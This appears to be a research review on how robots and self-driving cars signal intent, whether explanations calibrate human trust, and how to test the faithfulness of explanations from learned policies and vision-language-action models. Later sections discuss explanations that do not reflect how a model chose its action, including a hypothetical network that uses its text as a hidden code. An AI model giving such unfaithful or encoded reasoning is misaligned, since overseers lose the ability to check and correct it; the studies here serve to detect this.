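A signal could also show how certain the vehicle's software is, which might discourage overtrust. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty on Display*, had 26 people cross a virtual street at night in front of a driverless car. In some trials, a screen on the car displayed "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence level of 90% or 20%. In others, the car braked unevenly to suggest hesitation. In every trial, the car stopped and projected a green crosswalk.

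People felt safer and trusted the car more when it displayed its confidence as a percentage than when it braked unevenly, and they preferred high confidence to low. But the car braked smoothly whenever it displayed a percentage, which may account for much of the difference. No trial combined smooth braking with the crosswalk alone, so the study can't show that adding a percentage is better than leaving it out. Four people mistook the percentage for the battery level.

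Even people who understand that the number means confidence may not know what it refers to. A figure of 20% could be the chance that a pedestrian is there, that the pedestrian wants to cross or that the car will stop. Pedestrians mainly need to know the chance that the car will stop, and a car with only a 20% chance of stopping shouldn't project a crosswalk. The percentages didn't come from a real driving system, and the car stopped just as reliably at 20% as at 90%, so the experiment couldn't test whether such numbers help people match their trust to a car's reliability. Luo and colleagues also cite a study of delivery robots in which showing confidence made the robots seem more predictable but had no significant effect on most other measures.

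A signal that a robot is uncertain may be more useful to bystanders when they can do something about it. For *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a robot that looked like a delivery robot and steered it by remote control. When it got stuck, as staged, at something ambiguous, such as a puddle full of leaves, a pair of lenses flipped open. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture with the confusing object highlighted and a request for help, which they could answer aloud. The researchers didn't have the robot ask aloud because that could make passers-by feel obliged to respond.

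Yu and colleagues tested the robot in three places over nine days. At first, most people walked past without paying it much attention. Adding a flagpole that waved and pointed didn't increase engagement much, so the researchers also tried a two-note beep. They still see potential in asking bystanders for help, both to get robots moving again and to make the public more accepting of them. The early results also show a weakness of laboratory studies. Participants know they are supposed to watch the vehicle, but many people on a real street may never look at the signal.

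People sometimes help robots even when no display prompts them to. Yu and colleagues cite observations of pedestrians clearing obstacles, pushing delivery robots through snow and pausing their own work to let robots pass. Other researchers worry that companies may come to depend on this unpaid labor.

Bystanders and researchers may also misjudge whether a robot is making its own decisions. Yu and colleagues give an example of an uncertain robot that appears to be the one at the Hollywood crime scene. According to the company, a person was driving that robot. A light showing whether a person or software was in control could have prevented the confusion.

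### People who can't see or hear the signal

A light band or projected path is useless to someone who can't see it. Colley and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with visual impairments preferred clear speech to other kinds of signal. Speech can convey what a vehicle is doing, but listeners also need to know which vehicle it comes from and whom it is for. Tran and colleagues note that sounds are hard to make out on noisy streets and could become confusing if many vehicles used them. Vibrations from a phone or watch can be felt despite the noise, but only by people who carry a suitable device.

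False signals could be especially dangerous for blind pedestrians. Some people in the simulator stepped back when they saw that the car wasn't slowing, but a blind person who heard "stopping" would have to detect the mistake by ear.

Sounds and speech don't work for everyone either. *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026) examines visual and auditory signals for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. A vehicle that gives the same message in light and sound would reach more people than one that uses either alone. A blind person also couldn't use the lenses on Yu and colleagues' robot, and many wheelchair users would struggle to bend down to them.

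There is little research on the needs of people with differences in mobility, senses or cognition. Tran and colleagues counted 11 publications that focused on these differences. Despite its title, *eHMI for All* required participants to have normal or corrected vision and a driving license, and all were between 21 and 30.

Crosswalk signals that use sound or vibration caused a similar dispute in the twentieth century. Even the major organizations representing blind people in the United States disagreed about whether the signals were necessary, and critics worried that badly designed ones would increase risk or encourage people to rely on them too much. The debate gradually shifted to which intersections needed the signals and whether they should use tones, vibration or speech.

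## Do explanations help operators and passengers trust a robot the right amount?

People will sometimes follow a robot even after they have seen it get lost. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a room and then staged a fire. The robot pointed the way out without giving reasons, and all 26 followed its directions, although half of them had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

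Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, controlled by a hidden researcher. When it performed badly, it entered the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before finding the conference room. Once the participant was inside with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, the robot, now lit with red LEDs, was pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the participant had come in through was marked with exit signs.

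The researchers recruited 42 volunteers in all and made the robot behave worse with some of them. In several cases the robot stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down. Participants questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and some still followed it toward a dark room blocked by furniture.

Trust isn't the only possible explanation. The participants had volunteered for an experiment, and anyone who suspected the smoke was part of it had no reason to fear a wrong turn. The smoke was also in the hallway they had come in by, so another exit may have looked sensible. A robot that can't find a conference room may still be able to lead people to an exit. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, point out that people may use a system without considering whether they trust it. In an emergency, they may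 also welcome someone to share the blame if things go wrong.

We also don't know whether people would have followed a human guide just as readily. Schneier (2016), in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, asks how the robot would compare with a man in a hazmat suit or a panicky student. If people would follow any of them, the experiment shows more about emergencies than about robots. It was also small. All 13 people who had seen the robot get lost followed it, but with a sample that size, the true share who would follow could be as low as about 75%.

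A later experiment suggests that the high rate of following was probably not due to chance. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot Guided Evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning, and a robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% followed it, in a study of 112 people. But they had come for an experiment, and following a robot to a real exit is overtrust only if people had good reason to doubt the robot.

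Robinette and colleagues concluded that a robot in a dangerous situation must either work perfectly or clearly show when it is malfunctioning, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* An explanation might not reveal a malfunction. Nayyar (2020) notes that explanations have increased trust in robots when there was no emergency, so they might persuade more evacuees to follow a robot. That would help if the robot knew the way out but make things worse if it didn't. Explanations also take time, which is why emergency workers learn to avoid conversation.

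### How good experience reduces checking

Whether someone trusts a robot too much depends on how reliable it is, which the person may have no way of knowing. Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine going on a four-week safari and leaving their cat with a feeding robot. Each day they could either drive to another village to check on the cat or go on safari, out of contact. As the robot kept working, their reported trust rose quickly and they checked less often. Seeing a demonstration of the robot's skills or reading other people's reports had little lasting effect.

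In the fourth week, the robot failed three days in a row, and the cat died if its owner was on safari on those days. The participants may still have reasoned well, since checking less often was sensible after weeks without a failed feeding. Only the researchers, who had planned the failures, knew they were coming.

An explanation could help here if it showed that something was wrong before the cat went hungry. To test this, researchers need to use robots of known reliability and vary the explanation independently of that reliability.

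### The scout with a faulty camera

The best experiment of this kind is by Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*. They analyzed data from 140 people who worked online with a simulated robot scout. In each of three missions, the pair searched eight buildings. The robot scanned a building with a chemical sensor, a camera and a microphone, then declared it safe or dangerous. The participant decided whether to put on protective gear, which took time. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without the gear died in the game and had to search the whole town again.

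One version of the robot was always right, while another had a faulty camera that failed to detect gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. Some participants heard only the robot's verdict, while others also heard how confident it was ("I am 78% confident about this assessment") or what each sensor had detected. The software took these explanations directly from the probabilities and readings behind the verdict, so they accurately reflected how the robot had reached it. For example, the confidence figure dropped if the camera detected nobody but the microphone picked up hostile voices.

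The results for the faulty robot were:

| | Verdict only | Verdict and confidence | Verdict and sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported trust in its ability, out of 7 | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Followed its advice | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Made the correct decision | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Succeeded in the mission | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |

The robot was wrong about 16.7% of the time, so a person who always obeyed it would have been right about 83% of the time. People who heard only the robot's verdict were right less often than that, and people who heard either kind of explanation were right more often.

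The explanations did not significantly change how often people followed the robot, but they seem to have changed which advice people followed. With the confidence figure, people made the correct decision 7.3 percentage points more often than they followed the robot. This gap must come from cases where the robot was wrong, because whenever it was right, following it was the correct decision. People must have rejected bad advice in 12.0% of all cases and followed it in 4.7%, which means they followed about 28% of the bad advice and 96% of the good.

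By the same calculation, people who heard only the verdict followed 57% of the bad advice and 78% of the good. Those given sensor readings followed 34% of the bad advice and 91% of the good. These are rough estimates, because people who died in the game and started again may have met a different mix of buildings. Still, each kind of explanation appears to have reduced both overtrust and excessive distrust.

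With either explanation, people rated the faulty robot's ability almost as highly as they rated the perfect robot's when it gave no explanation (6.39). Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because it had become more useful to them, not because the explanations had hidden its fault, as one might conclude from the trust ratings alone. For the perfect robot, explanations made no significant difference to trust or decisions.

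### Explanations that don't help people decide

A true explanation can also be useless. In *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) report an earlier round of the same project. (A POMDP is a mathematical model for making decisions with incomplete information.) The robot in that round reported readings from its chemical sensor and camera but not its microphone. When the faulty robot reported that its camera had detected no gunmen, people still couldn't tell whether there were any.

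With this explanation, people made the correct decision 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the verdict alone. Trust barely differed, at 4.28 and 4.31. The large improvement came when the researchers added the microphone readings and the confidence figure. Mission success was 43.0% with two sensors and 93.7% with three. The researchers tested these versions later, on new participants, so some of the improvement could reflect differences between the groups. They also excluded 18 people with incomplete data, all of whom had received explanations. But the gap in mission success is probably too big for either problem to explain.

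The confidence figure improved decisions about as much as the sensor readings did, but it gave less information about the robot. People who heard it said they understood the robot's decision-making, even though a percentage doesn't show how the robot reached its conclusion. An operator could use the figure to avoid a dangerous building without learning that the camera needed repair.

*My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) summarizes a later experiment with a robot that learned from its mistakes over 45 buildings. People made significantly more correct decisions when the robot explained both its verdicts and what it had learned than when it explained only its verdicts or gave no explanation. After a mistake, for example, it might report that its estimate had been wrong and whether it would give the same advice next time. Such a report can help an operator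 decide how much weight to give the robot's next recommendation, which a reason for the current one may not do.

Gurney and colleagues also reanalyzed the data from the first project and found a problem with trust ratings. People who worked with the same version of the robot got the same sequence of recommendations, so differences in their results came from their own choices. But those who chose better rated the robot higher on benevolence and integrity. An extra 10 percentage points of correct decisions was associated with a benevolence rating about 0.3 points higher on the seven-point scale.

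Some of the trust people report after a successful mission may therefore reflect their own success. This probably isn't the main reason explanations raised trust in the faulty robot. The link between people's choices and their ratings of its ability was not significant, although only 78 people had complete ability ratings. Even if better decisions raised ability ratings as much as they raised benevolence ratings, a 20-point improvement in decisions would add only about 0.6, while trust in the faulty robot's ability rose by 1.8.

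### When talking is enough to keep people's trust

Explanations can raise trust without helping people decide when to rely on a machine. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people were told, before using an automated aid, why it might make mistakes. The explanation worked more or less as an excuse for those mistakes, and people trusted the unreliable aid more, though they couldn't use the explanation to recognize a particular mistake.

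A robot that makes a mistake may keep people's trust by speaking, even if it doesn't mention the mistake. Krantz, Balkenius and Johansson (2022), in *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots*, showed 227 people videos of a humanoid robot called Epi. When someone held up an object, a working Epi looked at it, and a faulty one turned its head in a random direction. In the first experiment, the robot recited facts about the object without mentioning where it had looked, and people's trust in the faulty and working robots did not differ significantly (p = 0.179). In a second experiment without speech, the faulty robot lost significantly more trust than the working one.

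People also rated the faulty robot that talked as more intelligent than the silent robot that worked properly (3.93 out of 5, against 3.31). But the experiments differed in more than speech. The researchers told the first group that they were comparing voices for a classroom robot, so those participants may have ignored where the robot looked. The second group was older, with an average age of 39 rather than 27, and believed the robot was reporting objects to an operator. The researchers also didn't directly test whether the fault reduced trust more in one experiment than in the other.

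If speech does have this effect, experiments on explanations should include a robot that talks just as much but gives no useful information, because a robot that explains itself usually also talks more. The scout that reported only two sensors came close to this, though its messages were written. The extra words didn't increase trust in it, so people don't always trust a robot more because it communicates more.

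Explanations can also help a robot regain trust after it refuses a request. In Webb, Huang and colleagues' *When Robots Say No* (2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help them halfway through. The robot told half the players only "I'm busy" and told the others that it had to help someone leave the building first. In both versions, it really did have to help someone leave, but the players couldn't see this.

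Trust on a ten-point scale fell by a similar amount in both groups, to 4.26 without the explanation and 4.74 with it. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 6.21 without the explanation and 7.89 with it, a significant difference (p = 0.026). A longer questionnaire, completed before and after the game, gave much weaker evidence that the explanation helped. Scores fell by 6.35 points out of 100 without the explanation and 5.79 with it. These drops are nearly the same size, although Webb and colleagues emphasize that only the drop without the explanation was significant.

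The players couldn't check whether the robot's reason was true, so an invented one might have worked just as well. They also needed the robot to put out some of the fires, so the game measured how much they said they trusted it, not whether they would have chosen to rely on it.

People may also judge the same action more favorably when a robot gives a fuller reason for it. In Lee, Praveena and Mutlu's *REX* (2024), 162 people read stories about a household robot that couldn't do what its owner asked. In one version of each story, the robot did nothing. In three others, it tried an alternative, such as putting groceries on the kitchen table because someone was painting the counter, and the level of detail in its explanation varied.

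When the robot named only the type of problem, 47.5% of responses called its alternative appropriate. The share rose to 67.9% when it gave the reason for the problem and 76.5% when it also explained its choice of alternative. One participant wrote that without such details, "I'd constantly have to supervise." Supervising less is reasonable if the details are true and the robot chooses well, but participants couldn't check either from the stories.

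The explanations did not make every action acceptable. In one story, the robot couldn't walk the dogs, so it opened the back door and let them out. About 65% of the responses called this inappropriate, often because of the risk to the dogs and the home. When Lee and colleagues tested more stories of this kind with 24 people and a physical robot, most of those who considered the safety risks wanted the robot to stop rather than improvise.

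### The most reassuring explanation

The part of a robot's software that is easiest to present convincingly may not be the part that makes the robot work well. For *A tale of two explanations* (2019), Edmonds, Gao and colleagues trained a robot to open medicine bottles, some with safety caps, from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a force-sensing glove. One part of the system learned which sequences of actions open a bottle, and another learned to choose the next action from the forces on the gripper. The robot did best when it used both, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A New Study Finds People Prefer Robots That Explain Themselves*.

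Participants watched the robot open bottles, with different explanations of its behavior, and rated their trust in it. Detailed, live displays of its internal decisions raised trust more than a written summary, such as a statement that the key actions were pushing and twisting the cap three times each. The parts of the system that contributed most to opening the bottles did not necessarily produce the explanations that raised trust most. A company that chose a display for its trust ratings could therefore leave out information an operator needs to predict a failure.

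Participants also watched new runs without explanations and predicted what the robot would do, which tests understanding better than asking people whether they understand. They never had to decide whether to let the robot open a bottle, so the experiment measured trust and prediction but not reliance.

### Mistakes that passengers notice

Bad explanations can also make people trust a good machine too little. In Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues' *What Did My Car Say?* (2025), 232 people watched videos from inside a simulated self-driving car. Each person saw nine situations three times. The driving was always safe and lawful, and only the explanation changed between viewings. For a car stopping for a pedestrian, the accurate version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version gave a cyclist as the reason, and a third also described the car as merging right.

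| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car, out of 10 | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would let the car drive | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation, out of 10 | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving, out of 10 | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

The drop in confidence surprised Kaufman and colleagues because the driving hadn't changed, but it may have been a sensible reaction. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist might make a worse mistake at the next crossing. That worry is justified if the explanations come from the same perception system that controls the brakes, because the error is then a warning about the driving. If a separate program writes the explanations afterwards, the error may reflect only a fault in that program.

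Confidence fell further when the wrongly announced action would have caused an accident. Participants seem to have cared about the consequences of the announced action as well as whether the explanation matched the road. They all saw each situation with all three explanations, which probably made the errors easier to notice. Many were students, and none faced any real risk. Their answers about letting the car drive were stated preferences, not decisions made in a moving car.

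Most of these experiments can't show overtrust because they don't compare how much people rely on the machine with how reliable it is. A rise in trust from 4 to 6 out of 7 could mean that people stopped underrating a good robot or started overrating a bad one. Krantz, Webb, Lee and their colleagues mainly collected ratings. The evacuation studies observed what people did, but gave little basis for judging how much they should have followed the guide. The scout experiment measured both trust and reliance with robots of known accuracy, so it can show that explanations helped. Wang (2018) recommends studying cases where people's behavior differs from the trust they report.

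### Mistakes that people can't notice

The passengers could compare the car's explanation with the road in front of them. A remote supervisor watching 20 robots may read "stopped for a pedestrian" without opening the camera feed. Even with the feed open, the supervisor would see the pedestrian but not whether the robot had stopped because of her, so an explanation can match everything a person sees and still give the wrong reason for what the robot did.

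None of the robot and driving experiments above tested this kind of explanation. The nearest evidence comes from language models answering exam questions. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, most of which they couldn't solve themselves. Each of the 125 participants saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correctly judging which were right. Participants were in five groups of 25, each given a different kind of explanation or none.

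| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full stated reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that stated reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures support this only weakly. People who saw the full reasoning accepted wrong answers no more often than people who saw no explanation. The one-sided argument raised the rate by about four points, but that could easily be chance, with only about 100 judgments of wrong answers per group. "False trust," the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation.

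People rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full stated reasoning. But a different model wrote that argument after the first model had answered, so it could not have been a record of how the first model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues also cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw explanations in isolation rated answers with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than answers with genuine ones.

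People didn't judge the model's answers more accurately when they found its stated reasoning helpful, either. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Unhelpful reasoning more often came with wrong answers, so people may have been right to treat their confusion as a warning. With the arguments written afterwards, people judged more accurately when they found them helpful. They judged 59.6% of answers correctly when they found the one-sided argument helpful and 50.0% when they didn't. For arguments on both sides, the figures were 64.0% and 50.9%.

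Exam questions differ from moving robots because an operator can often look at a camera feed or wait to see what happens. But when the operator can't check the robot's reason, a fluent explanation gives them little to judge it by. The group that saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, although this result also comes from a small sample. The scout robot's sensor readings helped people in much the same way. When it declared a building safe but reported hostile voices inside, its partner had a reason to doubt the verdict.

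## How can an explanation of a learned policy be tested for faithfulness?

Finding out whether a robot stopped because of a pedestrian requires experimenting on its software. If the robot used a planner, an engineer could delete the pedestrian from the planner's model and run it again, but a trained network has no such model to edit.

Researchers can get explanations from a finished network by training a simpler program to imitate it or by highlighting the parts of an image that seem to influence it. They can also build a network that writes out its reasoning before it acts, as many vision-language-action models (VLAs) do. VLAs are neural networks that take in camera images and text and output actions.

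### Imitating a network with a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the nearest person less than 2 meters away?", that ends in an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) describes a well-known way to get one from a trained network. Software records what the network does in each situation and trains a tree to make the same choices. When the tree then takes control, its mistakes lead to situations the network would have avoided, so the software records what the network would do there and trains a new tree on the larger record. The method gives extra weight to situations where a wrong choice would harm performance the most, and after several rounds it keeps the tree that performed best.

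The usual measure of how well a tree copies a network is its fidelity:

fidelity = test situations where the tree and the network choose the same action ÷ all test situations

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) tests its decision tree on 20,000 situations that the tree did not see in training. When the action is a continuous quantity, such as a motor's torque, a tree can't be expected to match the network exactly, so *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) measures the average squared difference between the tree's torques and the network's, and how closely the two rise and fall together.

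A tree can do the task well without copying the network closely. Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019), in *MoËT*, compared ordinary trees with combinations of small trees on CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. Both got the top score of 200, but the best ordinary tree matched the network's actions 97% of the time and the combinations over 99%. At 97%, a robot that chooses ten actions a second would depart from the tree about once every three seconds. Rare situations also have little effect on the average, so a tree could have high fidelity and still be wrong about the moment an investigator cares about.

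High fidelity may also require a tree too large to read. The trees in the multi-agent study had about 1,800 decision points each at a depth of 15. By contrast, one of Vasic and colleagues' CartPole policies was a single rule that pushes the cart right if a weighted sum of its position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn is above −1. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to turn a tree into sentences. These are easier to read, but they can be wrong because the tree differs from the network or because they misstate the tree.

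An explanation that reproduces a policy's every action may still not show how the policy chooses them. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks to drive a simulated taxi, using the same examples but different random starting weights. They checked every situation the networks could reach and found that 82 of the networks behaved identically over five jobs. A decision tree that copied one of the 82 perfectly would have copied them all, even though they seemed to rely on different information. Some relied more on the fuel level than on the taxi's horizontal position, and others did the opposite.

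Those rankings come from measuring how strongly a network's output responds to small changes in each input, which is a disputed measure of importance. Longer shifts gave better evidence that the networks differed. Among five of the networks that had behaved identically, the chance of completing seven jobs ranged from 0% to 100%. No explanation based only on their behavior over five jobs could have predicted which would fail.

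### Highlighting parts of an image

A saliency map colors the parts of an image that seem to affect a network's output most. Software can make one by calculating how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, or by blurring one patch at a time and measuring the effect. It can also use the network's attention weights, which control how much each part of the input contributes to a step of the computation. A map that highlights a pedestrian does not by itself show that the robot stopped because of her.

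In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain networks that play video games. In 11 papers they found 46 claims based on the maps, and only three came with any further experimental evidence. They then tested some claims of this kind by changing the game.

Atrey and colleagues tested a popular belief about networks trained to play Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Many people thought the networks learn to make a tunnel through the wall and aim for it, and the saliency map highlighted the area around the tunnel. The researchers shifted the bricks sideways, which moved the tunnel. If the network had learned to aim at tunnels, the highlighting should have moved too. Instead, it grew weaker or stronger depending on where the tunnel was.

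Atrey and colleagues' second game, Amidar, resembles Pac-Man. The saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character, so the researchers froze the score, ran it backwards or replaced it with random numbers. The network played worse, so the score did affect it. But the highlighting stayed much the same whether the network played slightly worse or much worse, so the maps couldn't show how it was using the score. The maps also seemed to highlight enemies more as they came near the player, but when the researchers measured this, they found no meaningful link between distance and highlighting. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but can't confirm them.

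They studied only two games and one type of network, but tests on image recognition had found similar problems. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), some methods can produce maps that are insensitive to the network's parameters, which store everything it has learned. In another test, researchers removed the pixels that the maps ranked highest and retrained the network. Several methods were little better than a random ranking.

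Robotics researchers often test a map by covering the region it highlights and checking whether the robot acts differently. But a covered image looks unlike anything in the training data, so the robot may fail because of the cover itself and not because it needed what was underneath. *See like a Robot* (2026) controls for this with masks of equal size. A robot arm succeeded 51.5% of the time when the mask covered an irrelevant area, and 52.5% when the same number of pixels was removed at random. It succeeded less often when the mask covered the target object and the robot, so the content of those regions mattered. The color of the cover can also affect the result. *VLA-Trace* (2026) averages results across several ways of replacing a region, including painting it black.

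Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, point out that attention weights in robot policies often highlight the background, and that they don't establish whether the action depends on a region. Their method blurs a random selection of image patches, measures how much the robot's intended action changes, and credits the squared change to the blurred patches. Each patch's score is its average over many random selections. They then calculate what share of the most influential patches lies on things irrelevant to the task, such as walls and shadows. This share helped predict how well a policy would cope with new conditions, since a robot that relies on the background will probably fail when the background changes.

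Maps made for the newest policies also do better than chance. In *GRAF-VLA*, Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026) tested their maps on a robot-arm model by hiding the highlighted regions or showing only those. The maps clearly beat random regions of the same size on two sets of simulated tasks. On one set, however, they beat a simpler attention-based map only when more than half of the image remained visible.

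A map that has passed a masking test tells us something about which regions the policy uses, but not what the policy responded to within them. A highlighted pedestrian might have mattered because she was a person, because she was close or because her coat was red. Masking can also miss a cause when there are two. For example, covering the pedestrian does not change the car's decision if a red light would have stopped it anyway.

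### From image to text to action

Stated reasoning is more specific than a colored patch. Suppose a driving model writes "Slowing for the pedestrian in the crosswalk" and then outputs a path along which the car slows down. The text comes first, but that doesn't mean it caused the slowing. There are several possible routes from the image to the path, and they differ in what happens when somebody edits the text:

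| Route | Result of editing the text |
|---|---|
| The image determines the text, and the text determines the path | The path changes to match the new text |
| The image determines the text and the path separately | The path stays the same |
| The path depends on both the image and the text | The path changes partly, or only when the image is unclear |
| The path depends on the presence or wording of the text but not its meaning | The path changes, but not to match the new text |

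Sometimes a model's design is enough to show that its reasoning can't be what steers the car, however sensible that reasoning sounds. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) left the driving model OmniDrive out of their experiments in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* because the part that plans the car's path doesn't receive the reasoning.

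Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves a robot's performance from reasoning that reflects how it chose its action. Text can do the first without the second. They divide a driving model's text into a scene description, a justification and a decision, such as "keep lane," and define faithfulness by what would happen if someone overwrote one of these steps with new content, z′. The model is faithful if:

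P(path | do(step = z′), image, earlier steps) = average of P(path | final step) over the later steps that follow from z′

The left side is the probability of each path after the overwriting. The word "do" means that someone has forced the change. This is necessary for a fair test because the model would usually write z′ by itself in a different scene, where the image might be what changed the path. On the right side, the model continues its text from z′ and chooses a path from the final step alone. The image and the earlier steps don't appear there, so they can't influence the path in any other way. If someone changes the decision from "keep lane" to "turn right," the model must plan a right turn, even though the image had led it to stay in its lane.

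This is a very strict standard. The words "turn right" don't include the curb's location, so a real car has to get some information directly from its cameras. The definition is more useful as an ideal against which to measure how far a model falls short.

Because the definition is hard to train for directly, Foutter and colleagues use a weaker requirement, consistency, and train a second network to judge it. They check whether the scene description fits the image, the justification fits the description, the decision fits the justification, and the path fits both the decision and the justification. The text passes only if all five pairs are consistent.

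Consistency is necessary for faithfulness because, in a faithful model, each step comes only from the one before. If the model writes "yield" but plans a path that speeds up, something other than the text must have influenced the path. But consistency isn't sufficient, because a model can work out its path directly from the image and still write a consistent explanation that has no effect on the path.

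The proof that consistency is necessary assumes a perfect judge and that each step follows from the meaning of the previous one. A network could in principle break the second assumption by using its text as a code in which "clear" leads it to brake. The text would then control the path while appearing to contradict it.

### Does the action match the text?

The simplest test of stated reasoning compares it with what the robot does. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies both the text and the car's intended change of speed as accelerating, maintaining speed or decelerating. Language is vague, so each can belong to more than one category, and the two agree if they share a category. The classification also depends on the car's current speed. At 2 meters per second, for example, "maintain speed to follow lane" counts as a plan to accelerate because the car has yet to reach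 a normal speed.

The scoring also has to keep long stops from dominating the result. At ten records a second, ten seconds at a red light produce 100 records, while two seconds of cruising produce only 20. Nguyen and colleagues therefore average results over each meter of road instead of each moment. Manalu and colleagues use a simpler measure. They check whether a car that announces a move to the left or right ends up on that side. Guessing would be right about half the time.

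Agreement between a model's text and its path doesn't show that the model acts on the text, because it could produce the two independently. The same pedestrian can lead to both the sentence and the braking. Agreement can also be low when the text does affect the path. For example, a car that brakes early may be almost stationary while its text still calls for slowing down, which the comparison counts as a mismatch. Nguyen and colleagues found both kinds of error in models that the next section covers.

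### Editing the text

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning affects its path by changing the text while keeping the image the same. Manalu and colleagues stop the model after it writes its reasoning, replace the text, and let it generate a path. They then measure the average distance between matching points on the old and new paths.

The crudest edit is to delete the reasoning text. If the path stays the same, the model didn't need the text in that scene, though it might in a scene where the cameras show less. If the path changes, that may only be because the model has never had to drive without text. Manalu and colleagues therefore also replace the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length. If the model drives normally with filler, it needs something in that position but not the content. Truncation, which researchers first used on language models, cuts the reasoning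 off partway. It can show that the later sentences weren't needed, but the model may have chosen its action in the first few words, or before writing any.

Reversing an explanation's meaning tests its content more directly. A language model might swap left and right in "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." Manalu and colleagues also use a fixed sentence that cancels the original decision, and real sentences taken from other scenes. A second language model classifies the decisions in the text to confirm that a rewrite has changed them.

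A reversed reason contradicts the image, which makes a small effect hard to interpret. A car should ignore the words "the road is clear" when a truck is in front of it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that strong visual evidence can hide an influence that the text has in less obvious scenes, so they also test edited text on empty roads.

A large effect can mislead too, because how far the path moved doesn't show whether it moved in the direction the new text called for. Nguyen and colleagues check the direction, and they also shuffle the words. If scrambled text has the same effect as the original, as it did in one driving model, the effect can't come from what the sentences mean.

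### Controls and a worked example

Replacing text inside a running driving model can change its path for reasons unrelated to the words. To check for this, researchers take out the model's own text and put the same text back, which should leave the path unchanged. In Nguyen and colleagues' 24 checks, the difference was exactly zero. Researchers must also keep the random numbers the same, because many driving models build a path from random noise and could otherwise produce a different one each time.

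Reinserting identical text doesn't show how sensitive the model is to wording. For that, Manalu and colleagues use a paraphrase, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. They subtract its effect from the effect of the edit in the same scene:

effect of meaning = shift after the edit − shift after the paraphrase

The result is in meters, which are hard to compare between models that plan different distances ahead. The researchers therefore blank the cameras, measure how far the path moves, and express the effect of the text as a percentage of that distance.

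In an example with invented numbers, a car's model writes that it will move left around a stopped truck. Reversing the reason shifts the path by an average of 0.70 meters, paraphrasing it shifts the path by 0.10 meters, and blanking the cameras shifts the path by 3.0 meters.

effect of meaning = 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 meters

share of the camera effect = 0.60 ÷ 3.0 = 20%

The 20% figure means that reversing the text moves the path one-fifth as far as blanking the cameras does. It doesn't mean that the text makes 20% of the decision, because the figure would rise to 50% if blanking the cameras moved the path by only 1.2 meters, even if the text had the same effect. Blanked cameras are also an unnatural input, and a model might respond by stopping, continuing as before or behaving erratically.

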